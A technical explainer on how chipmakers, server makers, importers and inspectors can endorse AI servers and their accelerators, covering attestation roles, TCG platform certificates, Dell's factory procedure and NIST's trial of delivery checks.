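# Endorsements of AI servers by server makers, importers and inspectors

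## What an endorsement is and what each signer can vouch for

An AI server is a computer built around several accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic when people train or run AI models. Some chipmakers, including NVIDIA, put a private cryptographic key inside these chips and sign a certificate for the key, so that a buyer can later check that a chip is genuine. This certificate is an endorsement, a signed statement in which someone other than the device vouches for the device, its key or its make-up. An endorsement from another party, such as the company that assembled the server, the importer or a customs office, is a second endorsement of the same hardware.

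An invented shipment helps to distinguish these parties. A server maker, or integrator, buys 1,000 accelerators and builds 125 servers with eight in each. An importer brings the servers into a second country, where customs officers clear them, and an operator installs them in a data centre. Some months later, an official asks the operator to show that the 1,000 accelerators in the hall are the 1,000 on the import papers. The chipmaker's certificates provide part of the proof, and the rest has to come from people who later handled the servers.

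### A key, a challenge and a signed answer

Suppose an inspector wants to know what one of the 1,000 accelerators is. The serial number on the casing is poor proof, since anyone can print a label. A key pair is much better. The chip signs messages with a private key it holds, and the matching public key lets anyone check those signatures but not produce them.

1. The inspector's software picks a long random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip.
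2. The chip signs the nonce together with a report on itself, which covers things like its model and firmware.
3. The software obtains the chip's certificate, in which the chipmaker signed the chip's public key.
4. The software checks the chipmaker's signature on the certificate against a chipmaker key that it already holds. It then uses the public key in the certificate to check the chip's signature on the report, and it compares the nonce in the report with the one it sent.
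5. Finally it compares the contents of the report with a policy that the inspector's office has written, for instance a list of acceptable models and firmware versions.

The exchange is called an attestation, the chip's signed report is the evidence, and the party that checks it is the verifier. Each step blocks a particular fraud. Without the nonce, a seller could record a genuine chip's answer and replay it for a counterfeit. Without the certificate, the seller could generate a new key pair, load it into the counterfeit and sign whatever the inspector sent. If the policy required only valid signatures, a genuine chip would pass even if it were the wrong model or had its debugging functions switched on.

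NVIDIA's documentation describes the same arrangement in a product, the switch tray that links accelerators in its GB200 NVL system. Five parts of the tray can each give evidence, and each has a private key that only it can access. For each key, NVIDIA supplies a chain of certificates that ends at its own certificate authority. Whoever requests evidence can supply a 256-bit nonce, but the tray's command line doesn't require one. If an outside inspector leaves it out, the tray's management controller generates one, and the inspector gets a validly signed answer with no proof that it is new.

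A correct nonce shows only that the device signed the report after the verifier chose that number, according to *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The values in the report can be older, because a device may measure its firmware at start-up and sign the result much later. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body for the internet, published the document as RFC 9334 in January 2023. It is an informational document rather than a standard, and is useful mainly for its vocabulary.

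### Device, endorser, verifier, relying party

Birkholz and colleagues divide the work into roles. The attester is the device that produces evidence. An endorser, typically a manufacturer, signs statements that help others judge whether the evidence is authentic and what else the device can do. The verifier applies its policy to the evidence and the endorsements and issues a result, which the relying party acts on, for example by admitting a machine to a network. Another role supplies reference values, the known-good measurements that the verifier compares with the evidence.

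The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium that writes specifications for security chips, defines nearly identical roles in its *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025). It defines an endorser slightly more broadly, as a supply-chain company whose manufacturing, "productization" or other procedures establish what makes the device trustworthy. *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), an IETF draft that would update RFC 9334, also names certification bodies as possible endorsers. So the basic scheme does not reserve the role for the chipmaker.

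One organisation can hold several roles. A customs office at the border of the importing country acts as verifier when it challenges the accelerators, and as relying party when it decides whether to release the goods. If it then signs a lasting statement about the servers, which the data-centre operator's verifier later uses as an input, it also becomes an endorser. The order of work inside the verifier matters too. The contents list of the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), a release candidate from June, puts authentication of the inputs first, then translation into a common internal form, and then appraisal.

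A device can sign its own report, but it still needs an endorser because checking has to start from its root of trust, the part whose key and start-up code everything else relies on. In its H100 accelerator, NVIDIA places the root of trust on the chip itself. A faulty or compromised root of trust could produce false reports, and nobody could detect the problem from those reports alone. The Trusted Computing Group therefore requires an endorsement of the root of trust. Someone outside the device who knows how the part was made has to vouch for it.

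A server with eight accelerators contains many devices that give evidence. Birkholz and colleagues call this a composite device, and their example is a large router with a computer in each slot. One lead attester collects the others' evidence, adds its own evidence about the layout of the whole and passes everything to the verifier. The evidence about the layout is only as good as the lead attester's root of trust. In the example shipment, that root of trust belongs to the server and the chipmaker may never have seen it, so it makes sense for the server maker to endorse it.

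The word "attestation" has two meanings, which causes confusion in trade and customs work. Slides from the Trusted Computing Group (2024) quote two definitions from NIST, the US standards institute. In one, a device signs measurements and somebody checks the signature. In the other, a body issues a statement that something has met specified requirements. An inspection certificate is an attestation only in the second sense, and in the IETF's vocabulary it is an endorsement.

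### What the chipmaker's certificate covers

In its certificate, the chipmaker claims only that a particular key sits inside a genuine chip of a particular model. Birkholz and colleagues give a nearly identical example of an endorsement, in which a manufacturer certifies a public key whose private key exists only inside the hardware. The chipmaker can make this claim because it controlled the step that paired the key with the chip. For the security chip in its switch tray, NVIDIA describes a root authority, an intermediate authority at its headquarters and, below these, an authority at the provisioning facility that certifies each device directly. The signer of the device's certificate is therefore close to the production line.

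Nothing that happens after production is recorded in the certificate. Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 claims that its verification software can return for each accelerator after a complete check, among them the hardware model, a unique identifier, the firmware versions, the status of the certificates and whether debugging is on. There is no field for the server, its maker, the importer, the owner or the location. The closest is an optional field with the accelerator's links to NVSwitches, the chips that connect accelerators to one another, which hints at its neighbours but not at whose server they are in.

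The same gap exists for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the mainboard with its own certified key. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) leaves out of scope how to identify a genuine TPM as the expected TPM in the expected device. For that it refers readers to the platform certificate, a signed list of a server's roots of trust and components. According to the Trusted Computing Group, any entity can issue one, though the first usually comes from the platform's manufacturer.

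In the example shipment, the chipmaker knows from its sales ledger that 1,000 accelerators went to the server maker. It does not know which eight ended up in the 37th server, who imported that server, or whether it is still in the hall. A chipmaker that also builds complete servers would know which accelerators are in each one. If the operator set its verifier to accept any accelerator with a valid certificate from the chipmaker, the verifier would accept every healthy accelerator of that make in the world as one of the operator's own.

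Birkholz and colleagues warn against treating all devices from one manufacturer alike. A company that checked laptops this way before letting them onto its network would admit strangers' laptops along with its own. They suggest that the owner either load each device's individual key into the verifier or run its own endorser that signs only for devices it owns. The second option is easier when there are many devices, so it is probably the better choice for 1,000 accelerators. It adds a second endorsement, signed by the owner.

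### Claims about a model and claims about one unit

The laptop example depends on the difference between a claim about a design, such as "this model reaches a certain speed", and a claim about one object, such as "this accelerator is in the 37th server". The difference matters to anyone who issues or checks endorsements, because even a good signature on the first claim doesn't show whether the second is true.

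Test laboratories mostly make claims about models. A laboratory might measure three accelerators and sign a statement that the model, with a given firmware version, reaches a given performance. The IETF's draft format for such data, *CoRIM* (2026), lists testing and certification data for a hardware or firmware module as typical contents of an endorsement because they do not appear in evidence. To apply the laboratory's finding to the 640th accelerator in the shipment, which the laboratory never tested, a verifier also needs proof that this unit is of the tested model and runs the tested firmware. The chipmaker's certificate and the unit's own evidence provide that proof.

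Thaler and colleagues call this type of endorsement conditional. In one of their examples, a security certification applies to a device if its serial number falls within a certain range and its firmware has a certain configuration. The verifier counts the claim only after checking that the conditions are met. The laboratory's finding can therefore stop applying without any change in the hardware. If the operator installs new firmware on the 640th accelerator, the condition is no longer met, and the laboratory's finding no longer supports the performance figure.

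An official who checks only the model of each chip can count too many. Suppose an operator with 1,000 accelerators secretly sells eight and forwards the challenges meant for them to eight of the remaining chips. An official who checks only the model receives 1,000 cryptographically valid answers from 992 chips. An official who also compares the chips' unique identifiers finds that eight of them occur twice.

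### Who knows what first-hand, and for how long

A signer has first-hand knowledge of a claim if it made, handled or measured what the claim describes. Otherwise it relies on papers, such as invoices, declarations and other people's certificates. In the table, "papers" means that the signer could repeat the claim but would be relying on someone else.

| Claim | Chipmaker | Server maker | Importer | Customs or inspection body | Test laboratory | Goes stale |
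|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | First-hand for the chip | First-hand for the server, papers for the chip | Papers | Papers | Papers | Never |
| Model and performance | First-hand | Papers, or first-hand if it runs its own tests | Papers | Papers, or a challenge that rests on the chipmaker's certificate | First-hand for its samples | Model: never. Performance: with new firmware or settings |
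| Assembly (which chips are in which server) | None | First-hand | Papers | First-hand for servers it opens | First-hand for its samples | At the first repair or exchange of parts |
| Condition on arrival | None | None | First-hand if its own staff unpack | First-hand for servers it examines | None | As soon as someone opens or moves the server |
| Owner | Knows its own customer | Knows its own customer | First-hand at import | Papers | None | At the next sale |
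| Location | None after dispatch | None after dispatch | Delivery address | First-hand during the inspection | None after return of the samples | When the server moves |

The entries are based on what each party normally handles, so an unusual contract would change some of them. Under most such contracts, the chipmaker would still sign the claims that never go out of date, and most of the claims that need another signer could still go out of date. The chipmaker can sign its claims once, at the factory, and they stay true for the life of the chip. An importer who signs a statement of ownership takes on a duty to correct it if the owner changes.

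Claims about things that can change need an expiry date, but they can become false before that date. Thaler and colleagues separate static claims, which describe something that cannot change and need no check of timeliness, from dynamic claims, which need the same care as evidence. They add that a party who passes endorsements along may show an old one that has not expired and withhold the newer one that replaced it. Suppose the importer signs a statement in March, valid for one year, that the operator owns all 125 servers, and in June the operator sells ten of them. In September the operator can still produce the March statement, with a valid signature and six months left. A verifier can avoid relying on the outdated statement only if it gets the current set of endorsements directly from the importer or checks a list of withdrawn ones.

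A signer should be wary of putting everything into one document. A certificate that covered both a server's model and its location would need replacing each time the server moved, even though the model had not changed. The Trusted Computing Group allows a platform certificate to be separate from the key's certificate when the details it lists have a different lifespan from the key's.

With several signers, the verifier's policy has to settle whose statements to accept on which subjects. Thaler and colleagues stress that a plain list of trusted endorsers is not enough, because a supplier of operating systems may be a good authority on its software but not on the hardware. The verifier also has to set the policy itself, since accepting whichever endorser the device's evidence named would let the device choose who vouches for it. For the example shipment, a sensible policy would accept the chipmaker's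 statement on the model, the server maker's on the assembly, and the statement of whoever opened the crates on the condition on arrival. It would disregard a statement by the importer on what the chips can do. Whether a server maker or inspector is careful and honest is a separate question from whether it was in a position to know.

### When a second signature adds nothing

An importer might read the chipmaker's certificates for 1,000 accelerators and then sign a statement for each one that it is a genuine chip of the stated model. The buyer would then have two signatures per accelerator, but the importer's statements would repeat any mistakes in the chipmaker's records.

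In terms of probability, let G stand for "the accelerator is genuine", C for the chipmaker's record and S for the second signature. An importer who looks only at C is just as likely to sign for a fake with a clean record as for a genuine chip with one:

P(S | C, G) = P(S | C, not G)

By Bayes' rule, P(G | C, S) = P(G | C), so the second signature does not change the buyer's confidence.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten of the 1,000 accelerators are counterfeits with clean records because a thief extracted the keys from ten genuine chips. The copying importer signs for all 1,000, so 1% of the chips it endorses are counterfeit. An inspection body runs its own physical test, which catches eight of the ten and passes every genuine chip. It signs for the other 992, of which two, about 0.2%, are counterfeit. The inspector's signature is useful because the inspector withholds it from chips that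 fail the test.

Intel Trust Authority, a commercial attestation service, shows how a second signature can depend on the first. Intel checks the evidence from the server's main processor itself, but it sends the accelerator's evidence to NVIDIA's verification service and then signs a token that includes the claims about the accelerator. One request can cover up to eight NVIDIA accelerators. In IETF terms, the token is a verifier's result rather than an endorsement. It is useful because, as Birkholz and colleagues note of such results, the relying party then needs a trust relationship with one signer instead of several. But anyone who reads the token as Intel's independent opinion of the accelerator counts NVIDIA's opinion twice. The importer's copied statements are useful in a similarly limited way, since they may give the buyer a second company to hold liable.

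A second signer can rely on the chipmaker's certificate and still add information. If the importer's staff unpack the 37th server, send a fresh nonce to each of its eight accelerators and check the answers against the chipmaker's certificates, they depend entirely on the chipmaker for the claim that the chips are genuine. But they can add that these eight keys answered on this date in the server with this serial number, provided they also made sure that the answers came from that machine and not over a cable from somewhere else. The copied statements contain none of this, and the importer could have signed all 1,000 of them without opening the crates, even if the crates were empty.

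## How a server maker issues a platform certificate

The server maker knows which eight accelerators are in the 37th server because its own staff put them there. It can vouch for this by signing a platform certificate. The Trusted Computing Group published the current version of the format, 2.1, in January 2026.

### What the issuer puts into it

Most of the basic fields already existed in version 1.1, and the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020) marks each as required or optional.

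The issuer has to identify the server's root of trust, which in version 1.1 is always a TPM. The TPM's maker has already certified a key inside it, the endorsement key, and the server maker refers to that certificate by issuer name and serial number. A verifier can then challenge the TPM in a server to find out whether the platform certificate belongs to that server or to another of the same model. The group tells companies not to issue a platform certificate unless they are satisfied that the server contains the TPM it identifies. If factory staff mix up the files of two servers, each certificate will have a valid signature but identify the other server's TPM.

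Under version 2.1, a certificate can cover several roots of trust, including ones that are not TPMs. One example from the Trusted Computing Group is DICE, its scheme for giving small devices a cryptographic identity with very little hardware. The issuer also vouches for the "trusted building block", the part of the root of trust outside the TPM. On a PC, this includes the first start-up code that takes measurements and the connection between that code's storage and the mainboard.

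The server maker may add claims about security evaluations, such as a level under Common Criteria, an international evaluation scheme. Version 1.1 also has a status field for the level, with three possible values: designed to meet the level, evaluation in progress, and evaluation completed. A checker who reads only the level could wrongly assume that the evaluation was completed.

The certificate must state the server's maker, model and version. The serial number is optional unless an organisation wants to use the certificate to match its machines' serial numbers to their TPMs, in which case the issuer must include a serial number that the customer can see. A customs officer with a list of serial numbers on the import papers needs to make the same match, so a certificate without a serial number would be of little use at the border.

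The component list is optional too. Version 1.1 puts it among properties that are "not security related", because the profile mainly concerns the TPM. For an AI server, though, the list is the main reason to want the certificate. Each entry must contain the component's class (a code for the kind of part), maker and model. The serial number, revision, network addresses and whether the part is replaceable on site are optional. A server maker could therefore list eight accelerators by class, maker and model alone and still comply. The buyer would learn that the server left the factory with eight accelerators of that model, but could not tell from the list whether someone had since swapped one for another of the same model. In the group's description of version 2.1, the serial number is again something that an entry "can" include. A buyer who needs serial numbers should require them in the purchase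 contract.

An entry can also point to the component's own platform certificate. This suits AI servers when the server maker buys the board with the eight accelerators as a finished assembly. The board's supplier could sign a list of the accelerators, and the server maker could list the board and refer to the supplier's certificate. A verifier would check the server's certificate, then the board's, then any further certificates these lead to.

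Platform properties are pairs of names and values that the issuer can choose freely. One maker might write "factory" and another "assembly site" for the same property, and a verifier's software would not match the two. The issuer can publish its definitions at a web address that it includes in the certificate.

Version 1.1 also lets the issuer keep the component list itself at a web address. The issuer can add a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the list, but this is optional. Without a hash, the maker or someone who broke into its website could alter the list after signing, and the certificate's signature would still be valid. A careful verifier would reject an external list that has no hash.

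The issuer adds its own name and the period of validity, and signs all the fields together. The group doesn't expect a platform certificate to expire during the normal life of the server. The issuer can revoke it if someone compromises the certificate authority, or if the TPM or its endorsement key changes. Other changes to the parts need a delta platform certificate, a later signed statement of what changed.

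### A component list for the 37th server

The table below shows what the server maker might sign for one server in the example shipment. All names and numbers are invented. The table puts identical parts in one row, but a real certificate would have one entry per part.

| Entry | Maker | Model | Serial numbers | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole server | Server maker | S8, version 2 | S8-0037 | TPM with certificate no. 5520917 |
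| Mainboard | Server maker | S8-MB | MB-20417 | Not replaceable on site |
| Processors (2) | Processor company | P64 | P-77120, P-77131 | None |
| Accelerators (8) | Chipmaker | X1 | 0112, 0113, 0114, 0389, 0390, 0640, 0641, 0877 | Revision 3 |
| Network adapters (2) | Network company | N400 | N-3301, N-3302 | Addresses 00:00:5E:00:53:25 and 00:00:5E:00:53:26 |
| Drives (4) | Storage company | D7 | D-0091 to D-0094 | Replaceable on site |
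| Power supplies (6) | Power company | W3 | Not listed | Replaceable on site |

The accelerators' serial numbers are not consecutive, because factory workers take parts from whichever tray is open. An official with all 125 lists should be able to count 1,000 different accelerator numbers. If number 0640 also appeared in the list for the 90th server, the official would know which two servers to open. The missing power supply serial numbers don't matter, because nobody is trying to account for power supplies.

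The server maker's list of accelerators should include the identifier that appears in each accelerator's signed evidence, or a reference to its certificate. If the list has only numbers copied from labels, and the signed evidence contains different identifiers, an inspector will have no reliable way to match them.

### Attribute certificate or key certificate

An ordinary key certificate contains a public key signed by the issuer, while an attribute certificate has no key of its own. NSA Cybersecurity's *Glossary*, which accompanies an open-source issuing tool from the US National Security Agency, defines an attribute certificate as one that carries attributes bound to a holder's certificate, which here is the certificate for the TPM's key. Version 2.1 allows both kinds, and the choice affects what the issuer and verifier must do later.

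Suppose the server maker replaces a faulty accelerator in the 37th server after it has signed the certificate. If it used an attribute certificate, it can sign a corrected list and leave the TPM's key and certificate unchanged. If it put the list into a key certificate, it has to issue a new certificate for the same key, and everyone who stored the old one has to replace it.

The key certificate gives the verifier the server's key and the list of parts under one signature. With an attribute certificate, the verifier also needs the TPM's certificate and has to trust a second company, the TPM's maker. Attribute certificates also often need special tools, because ordinary certificate software is built around key certificates.

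An importer or inspection body would nearly always be better off with the attribute certificate. Such an organisation had no part in creating the server's key, and it can refer to the certificate that the TPM's maker issued. Several organisations can sign attribute certificates for the same server without asking one another, and a dispute about one certificate doesn't affect the others.

### From version 1.1 to version 2.1

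Version 1.0 appeared in 2018 and allowed both kinds of certificate. In version 1.1, of April 2020, the group dropped the key certificate, which it considered redundant, and introduced the component class, the tree of certificates for components, and the delta platform certificate. Version 2.0 followed in July 2024, and NSA Cybersecurity's *Which Spec Version?* confirms that the 2.x versions support key certificates again.

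Version 2.1 seems to be a modest revision of 2.0. NSA Cybersecurity's issuing tool treats them as one family because the two share a component structure and their certificates are built in generally the same way. The large change was from 1.1 to 2.0, when the group replaced the fixed fields for each component with "traits".

A trait is a single fact about a server or a component. In NSA Cybersecurity's *trait collection* it has up to four parts: a code for the type of value, a code for the category of fact, a code for the registry that the fact refers to, and the value itself. "The maker of this drive is the storage company" would be one trait and "its serial number is D-0091" another. Under version 2.x, an issuer can add a trait to record an unforeseen fact about one accelerator. The accelerator's entry in version 1.1 had no field for such a fact.

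The extra freedom makes certificates harder for software to read, because the software has to work out what a trait means before it can decode the value. NSA Cybersecurity's *Traits* describes how the agency's tool does this by checking the type code, then the name of the value, then the category. A verifier also needs a rule for traits that it doesn't recognise. Ignoring them would be simplest, but the verifier might then miss an inspector's most important remark. Converting a certificate to the older format can lose information, since some 2.x constructs have no exact equivalent in it.

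A related change concerns component class registries, which are published lists of codes for kinds of parts. Version 1.1 provided for three of them, but two were placeholders for lists that did not yet exist. The group filled one of the gaps with the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Component Class Registry* (2023) and added the Trusted Computing Group's *Storage Component Class Registry* (2024). Version 2.1 has four registries:

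- the group's own general list
- a list based on SMBIOS, the data about a machine's parts that its firmware supplies
- a list for storage devices
- a list for devices on PCIe, the connection through which processors usually reach accelerators and network cards

Naming the registry also shows how the issuer collected the information. In a worked example for a laptop, NSA Cybersecurity's *Full platform with traits* lists the firmware's maker as "American Megatrends International, LLC." and the drive's maker as "1C5C:1C5C:ACE42E". Software that reads the same drive by another route might report a brand name, and a verifier that compared the two texts would raise an alarm over an unchanged drive. A verifier that knows the registry can collect the details in the same way as the issuer and compare matching formats. The PCIe list is the natural choice for accelerators.

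Every certificate should contain the version of the profile that the issuer followed. The overview of the 2020 text requires this field, but its table of encoded fields only recommends it. A verifier should therefore be able to handle a certificate without a version number, if only by rejecting it.

### Dell's factory procedure

The best-documented factory procedure is Dell's Secured Component Verification. Dell paid NCC Group, a security company, to review it on its 14th- and 15th-generation servers in February 2021, and NCC Group's *Secured Component Verification* (2021) describes the steps:

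1. Dell receives an order and builds the server.
2. A script on the finished server collects identifying details of its components.
3. The factory's software builds a certificate from this inventory. It adds a public key whose private key sits in the iDRAC, Dell's management controller, which is a small separate computer that administrators use to control the server. It then sends a signing request to Dell's certificate authority.
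4. An intermediate authority at Dell signs the certificate. Dell keeps the signing keys in hardware security modules, devices built to use a key without releasing it.
5. The factory stores the signed certificate in the iDRAC.
6. Dell validates the inventory once more before it ships the server.

The script runs after assembly, so the certificate records what the factory built, which can differ from what the customer ordered. The second validation could catch a part swapped after signing or a certificate that ended up in the wrong machine. The signing request is the only inventory step that depends on a system outside the server, so a compromised factory computer has fewer chances to interfere. NCC Group adds that signing late gives Dell another chance to look for grey-market activity in its own factories.

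The procedure is weaker at establishing that the original inventory was correct. In 2021, only the iDRAC and the TPM in these servers could answer a cryptographic challenge, and Dell included only the iDRAC's identity in the inventory. For every other component, the script recorded whatever the component reported about itself. If a counterfeit accelerator with a false serial number had reached the production line, Dell would have signed the false number. NCC Group did not examine this risk, since its review covered attackers who intercept a server in transit and excluded compromised factory systems and components tampered with before assembly. Its favourable findings therefore apply only to the journey from the factory to the customer. Dell commissioned the review, which is now more than five years old.

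NCC Group calls the result an inventory certificate. A platform certificate under version 1.1, which was current at the time, has to refer to the TPM and cannot contain a public key for the server. Dell's certificate did not include the TPM's identity, and it contained the iDRAC's key. This may have changed since 2021, so a buyer whose software expects the Trusted Computing Group's format should ask Dell which profile and version it follows.

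Under the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Requirements for Certificates and RIMs (PRCR)*, a server maker should deliver a reference integrity manifest with the platform certificate. The manifest is a signed list of the firmware measurements that a verifier should expect. The requirements apply to business PCs and servers, and a reseller that customises a machine can supply its own versions of the two documents. Without the manifest, a buyer could confirm that a server contains the right parts and still miss altered firmware on its mainboard.

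### Issuing a certificate outside the factory

Dell built its procedure into a production line, but an issuer can also make platform certificates with free software, such as the agency's tool, paccor. According to NSA Cybersecurity, separate programs collect hardware details through SMBIOS, PCIe and the storage devices and write them to a file called the hardware manifest. Paccor uses this file to make a signed platform certificate. The issuer also has to supply its own certificate, the TPM's certificate, the validity dates and a few files with further attributes.

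The issuer supplies the TPM's certificate as a file, so it must make sure the file came from the TPM in that server. The hardware manifest need not come from the server. NSA Cybersecurity's *Hand-craft a hardware manifest* explains how to take it from another manufacturing system, generate it from inventory data or edit it by hand. These options are reasonable in a factory with good records, but a certificate made from an order database only shows what should be in the server, and the buyer can't tell from its format that it was made this way.

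The technical barrier for importers and inspectors is low, and the rules don't exclude them. In 2020 the Trusted Computing Group wrote that other entities "in the platform manufacturing supply chain" could issue platform certificates. That wording would cover an importer only if read broadly, and would hardly cover a customs office. The group has since opened the format to any issuer.

An inspection body could issue a second platform certificate when the 37th server arrives. Its staff would open the server, start it from their own drive, challenge the TPM, collect the list of components and compare the numbers on the boards with those the software reports. They would then sign a platform certificate dated that day. The buyer would have two lists for the same TPM, made weeks apart by two organisations, and could read both with the same software. If the lists agree, the server probably arrived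 with the parts it left with. If the maker's list has accelerator 0389 and the inspector's has 0951, someone has exchanged an accelerator or one of the lists is wrong, and the buyer knows which component to ask about.

But the format doesn't fit an inspector perfectly. In version 1.1, the issuer of a platform certificate asserts that the server incorporates its TPM and start-up code in the way the group's specifications require. Only the engineers who designed the server are in a good position to assert this, so an inspector that fills in the standard fields would be vouching for work it never saw. It could use the optional policy reference field to point to a document that limits its claim to the component list and the date of inspection. That helps a human reader, but a program that accepts or rejects whole certificates would probably not read it. The verifier's policy therefore has to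 specify that it accepts this issuer for components only.

An importer that merely copied the server maker's component lists would produce certificates in the same format as the inspector's. A buyer therefore needs the importer to describe how it collected the list, and the policy reference is a sensible place for that description.

### Which server makers issue them

Large makers other than Dell also work with such certificates. In a NIST project on checking the integrity of computing devices, Dell supplied a PowerEdge R650 server and its verification tool, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supplied a ProLiant DL360 Gen 10 server and a "Platform Certificate Verification Tool". HP, a separate company that makes PCs, supplied laptops, and Intel supplied one Lenovo laptop and one HP laptop.

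*Security features in Dell, HP, and Lenovo PC systems* (Principled Technologies, 2025) compares the three companies' PCs, not their servers, and is based on public documents without any testing. Dell commissioned the comparison and comes out ahead in it. It reports that HP's customers download their platform certificates from an online HP service and check them with an open-source program, while Lenovo relies on Intel's Transparent Supply Chain service. Principled Technologies counts this against Lenovo because it leaves part of the trust to a supplier. Someone who wants a second endorsement might prefer Lenovo's arrangement, since the company that assembles the machine would not be the only one vouching for it, but that would depend on whether Intel inspects the machines or signs a list that Lenovo sends.

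This evidence doesn't show whether a buyer can get a platform certificate with an eight-accelerator server in 2026. NIST's project used ordinary one-unit-high rack servers, which have no room for eight large accelerators. A company that certifies those servers might build its AI servers on another production line or have a contract manufacturer build them, and the signing step might not exist there. Even if the maker issues a certificate, its software might list the accelerator board as one part and leave out the eight accelerators on it.

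A buyer can ask the maker for a sample certificate from a finished server of the exact model. NSA Cybersecurity's *Credential Specification Version Attribute* shows that anyone can use paccor's view command to read which version of the profile a certificate follows. The component list will show whether there are eight accelerator entries, each with its own serial number. The sample won't show whether the factory made the list before or after its last repairs to the server, so the buyer has to ask separately.

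## How a buyer checks a platform certificate on delivery

Suppose a server arrives at an operator's data centre, and the server maker has sent a platform certificate that lists its eight accelerators. The operator can quickly check the signature, but this shows only that the server maker signed the list. To find out whether the listed parts are still in the server, the operator has to query the server itself, which somebody may have tampered with on the way.

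### The acceptance procedure

The operator needs the server maker's root certificate before the delivery and should get it directly from the maker, because a forger with access to the server could put a false root certificate on its drive. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), which describes the NIST project to which Dell, HPE, HP and Intel supplied machines, advises buyers to ask the maker for the whole certificate chain. A genuine platform certificate can fail the check if the software lacks an intermediate certificate.

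The check then goes as follows:

1. Staff connect the server to an isolated network and start it from their own copy of an operating system.
2. The checking software challenges the server's root of trust, usually the TPM or the management controller, to prove that it holds its private key.
3. The software checks the signature on the platform certificate and follows the chain of certificates up to the root certificate that the operator already holds.
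4. It collects a new inventory of the parts in the server.
5. It compares the new inventory with the signed list.
6. Staff decide what to do about each mismatch. Until then, the server stays on the isolated network.

Staff use their own system image because an attacker could have altered the one on the server's drive to return the signed list regardless of which parts were inside. Dell therefore sets its servers to start from the customer's network, and customers download the checking software from Dell's website. In its review of Dell's system, NCC Group recommends that customers also wipe the boot drive, reinstall the operating system and reset the iDRAC, Dell's management controller, to its factory settings before the check. An inspector who suspects tampering should copy the drive first, since wiping it would destroy evidence.

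The server's start-up firmware still runs before the operator's image. On the servers that NCC Group reviewed, the hardware checks the first firmware code against a key that nobody can change after manufacture, so an attacker would have trouble replacing that code. The operator can also check the firmware against the reference integrity manifest, as NSA Cybersecurity's software does.

The challenge would expose a thief who copied the 37th server's certificate to another server of the same model. A TPM's endorsement key usually can't sign messages, so the software encrypts a random value with the public key, and only the TPM with the matching private key can decrypt it.

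The order of the challenge and the chain check matters little, as long as both succeed before anyone relies on the comparison. Dell's server tool checks the signature and the chain first and then challenges the iDRAC. According to Diamond and colleagues, if one of these checks fails, the tool reports a failure without comparing any parts. One command in Intel's checking tool compares the serial number of the TPM's endorsement key, the server's serial number and the list of parts with the certificate. A matching serial number is weaker evidence than an answered challenge, because a fake TPM could be built to report any number. A buyer should ask whether the tool also issues a challenge.

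A failed challenge can have an innocent cause, such as the wrong certificate file or a new mainboard with a new TPM. A missing certificate should also count as a failure. On the Dell and HP laptops in the NIST project, the certificate was stored on a drive partition, where anyone with access to the drive could have deleted it.

After the comparison, Dell's tool prints either "Validating System Inventory: Match" or "Validating System Inventory: Mismatch". According to the manual for Dell's PowerEdge T560 server, a mismatch comes with a summary of the expected component and the detected one.

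With other software, the result depends on the buyer's settings. The US National Security Agency (NSA) publishes a free checking program called HIRS (Host Integrity at Runtime and Start-up). Dell's *How to Validate Secured Component Verification (on Device) Certificates*, a guide for PCs, explains that HIRS users must set a policy for which parts of the device and the certificate to validate. An operator could therefore make every server pass by switching off the component check, so an official who accepts the operator's results should also ask for the policy.

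Less drastic settings can also hide changes to components. In February 2024, a user of the NSA's project page asked for a policy that ignores a component's revision, presumably because differing revision codes had caused false alarms. With such a policy, the check would also miss the replacement of an accelerator with an older revision.

### NIST's trial of the procedure

NIST tried the procedure on real products and published the results in December 2022 as Special Publication 1800-34. Staff tested laptops first, then servers, in three scenarios. In the first, a manufacturer or customer created the signed list. In the second, staff checked a machine that had arrived through channels they could not verify. In the third, they repeated the check while the machine was in use. The table shows how the arrangements differed.

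| Supplier | Machines | Where the buyer gets the certificate | Checking software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell | Laptops | Start-up partition of the drive | HIRS |
| Dell | PowerEdge R650 server | Management controller | Dell's own tool |
| HP | Laptops | Start-up partition of the drive | HIRS |
| HPE | ProLiant DL360 server | Management controller | HPE's own tool |
| Intel | Lenovo and HP laptops, a server with an Intel mainboard | Intel's download website | Intel's own tools |

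The staff needed a Windows-based system image for Dell's server, a Linux-based one for HPE's and a third for the laptops they checked with HIRS. They also wrote a program to convert the inventories from five sets of tools into a common format for the organisation's register of machines. A customs office that receives servers from many makers would face the same work, though newer versions of the certificate format may have made some of it easier.

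Seagate contributed three hard drives, which staff attached to the Intel server. Ordinary parts only report a model and a serial number, but these drives had their own certified keys and could answer challenges. Intel's tool used a timestamp as the challenge when it checked a drive's identity. Because timestamps are predictable, somebody who had held the genuine drive earlier could perhaps have made it sign future times and replayed the answers from a fake. The tool generated 16 random bytes for each separate check of the drive's firmware, which prevents such replays.

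The staff ran a few tests of whether the check would fail when it should. They gave Intel's laptop tools the factory data of another machine, then the platform certificate of another machine, and the check failed both times. They also changed the virtual hardware of a virtual machine after it had passed the check with HIRS, and the monitoring software detected the change. These tests were easy, and Diamond and colleagues describe none in which someone swapped a physical part inside a server or installed a part that reported a false identity. They say their analysis was neither comprehensive nor a simulated attack. The project is good evidence that buyers can carry out the procedure on machines from several makers, but it does not estimate how many altered servers the check would miss or how many sound ones it would reject.

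NIST deliberately excluded changes to the operating system and every safeguard that a customer can't verify electronically, which would include seals on a crate. It left signed firmware manifests for later, along with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), the standard that server components use to present certificates and answer challenges.

Some of the certificates were also unavailable to ordinary customers. HP signed its laptop certificates with an internal test authority, HPE used a demonstration authority, and Dell's machines came from a pilot programme.

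According to HPE's *iLO and the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM)*, the company's management controllers can now authenticate option cards through SPDM, starting with version 1.10 of the iLO 6 firmware. The controller can get more than a serial number from cards that support SPDM.

### NCC Group's review of Dell's check

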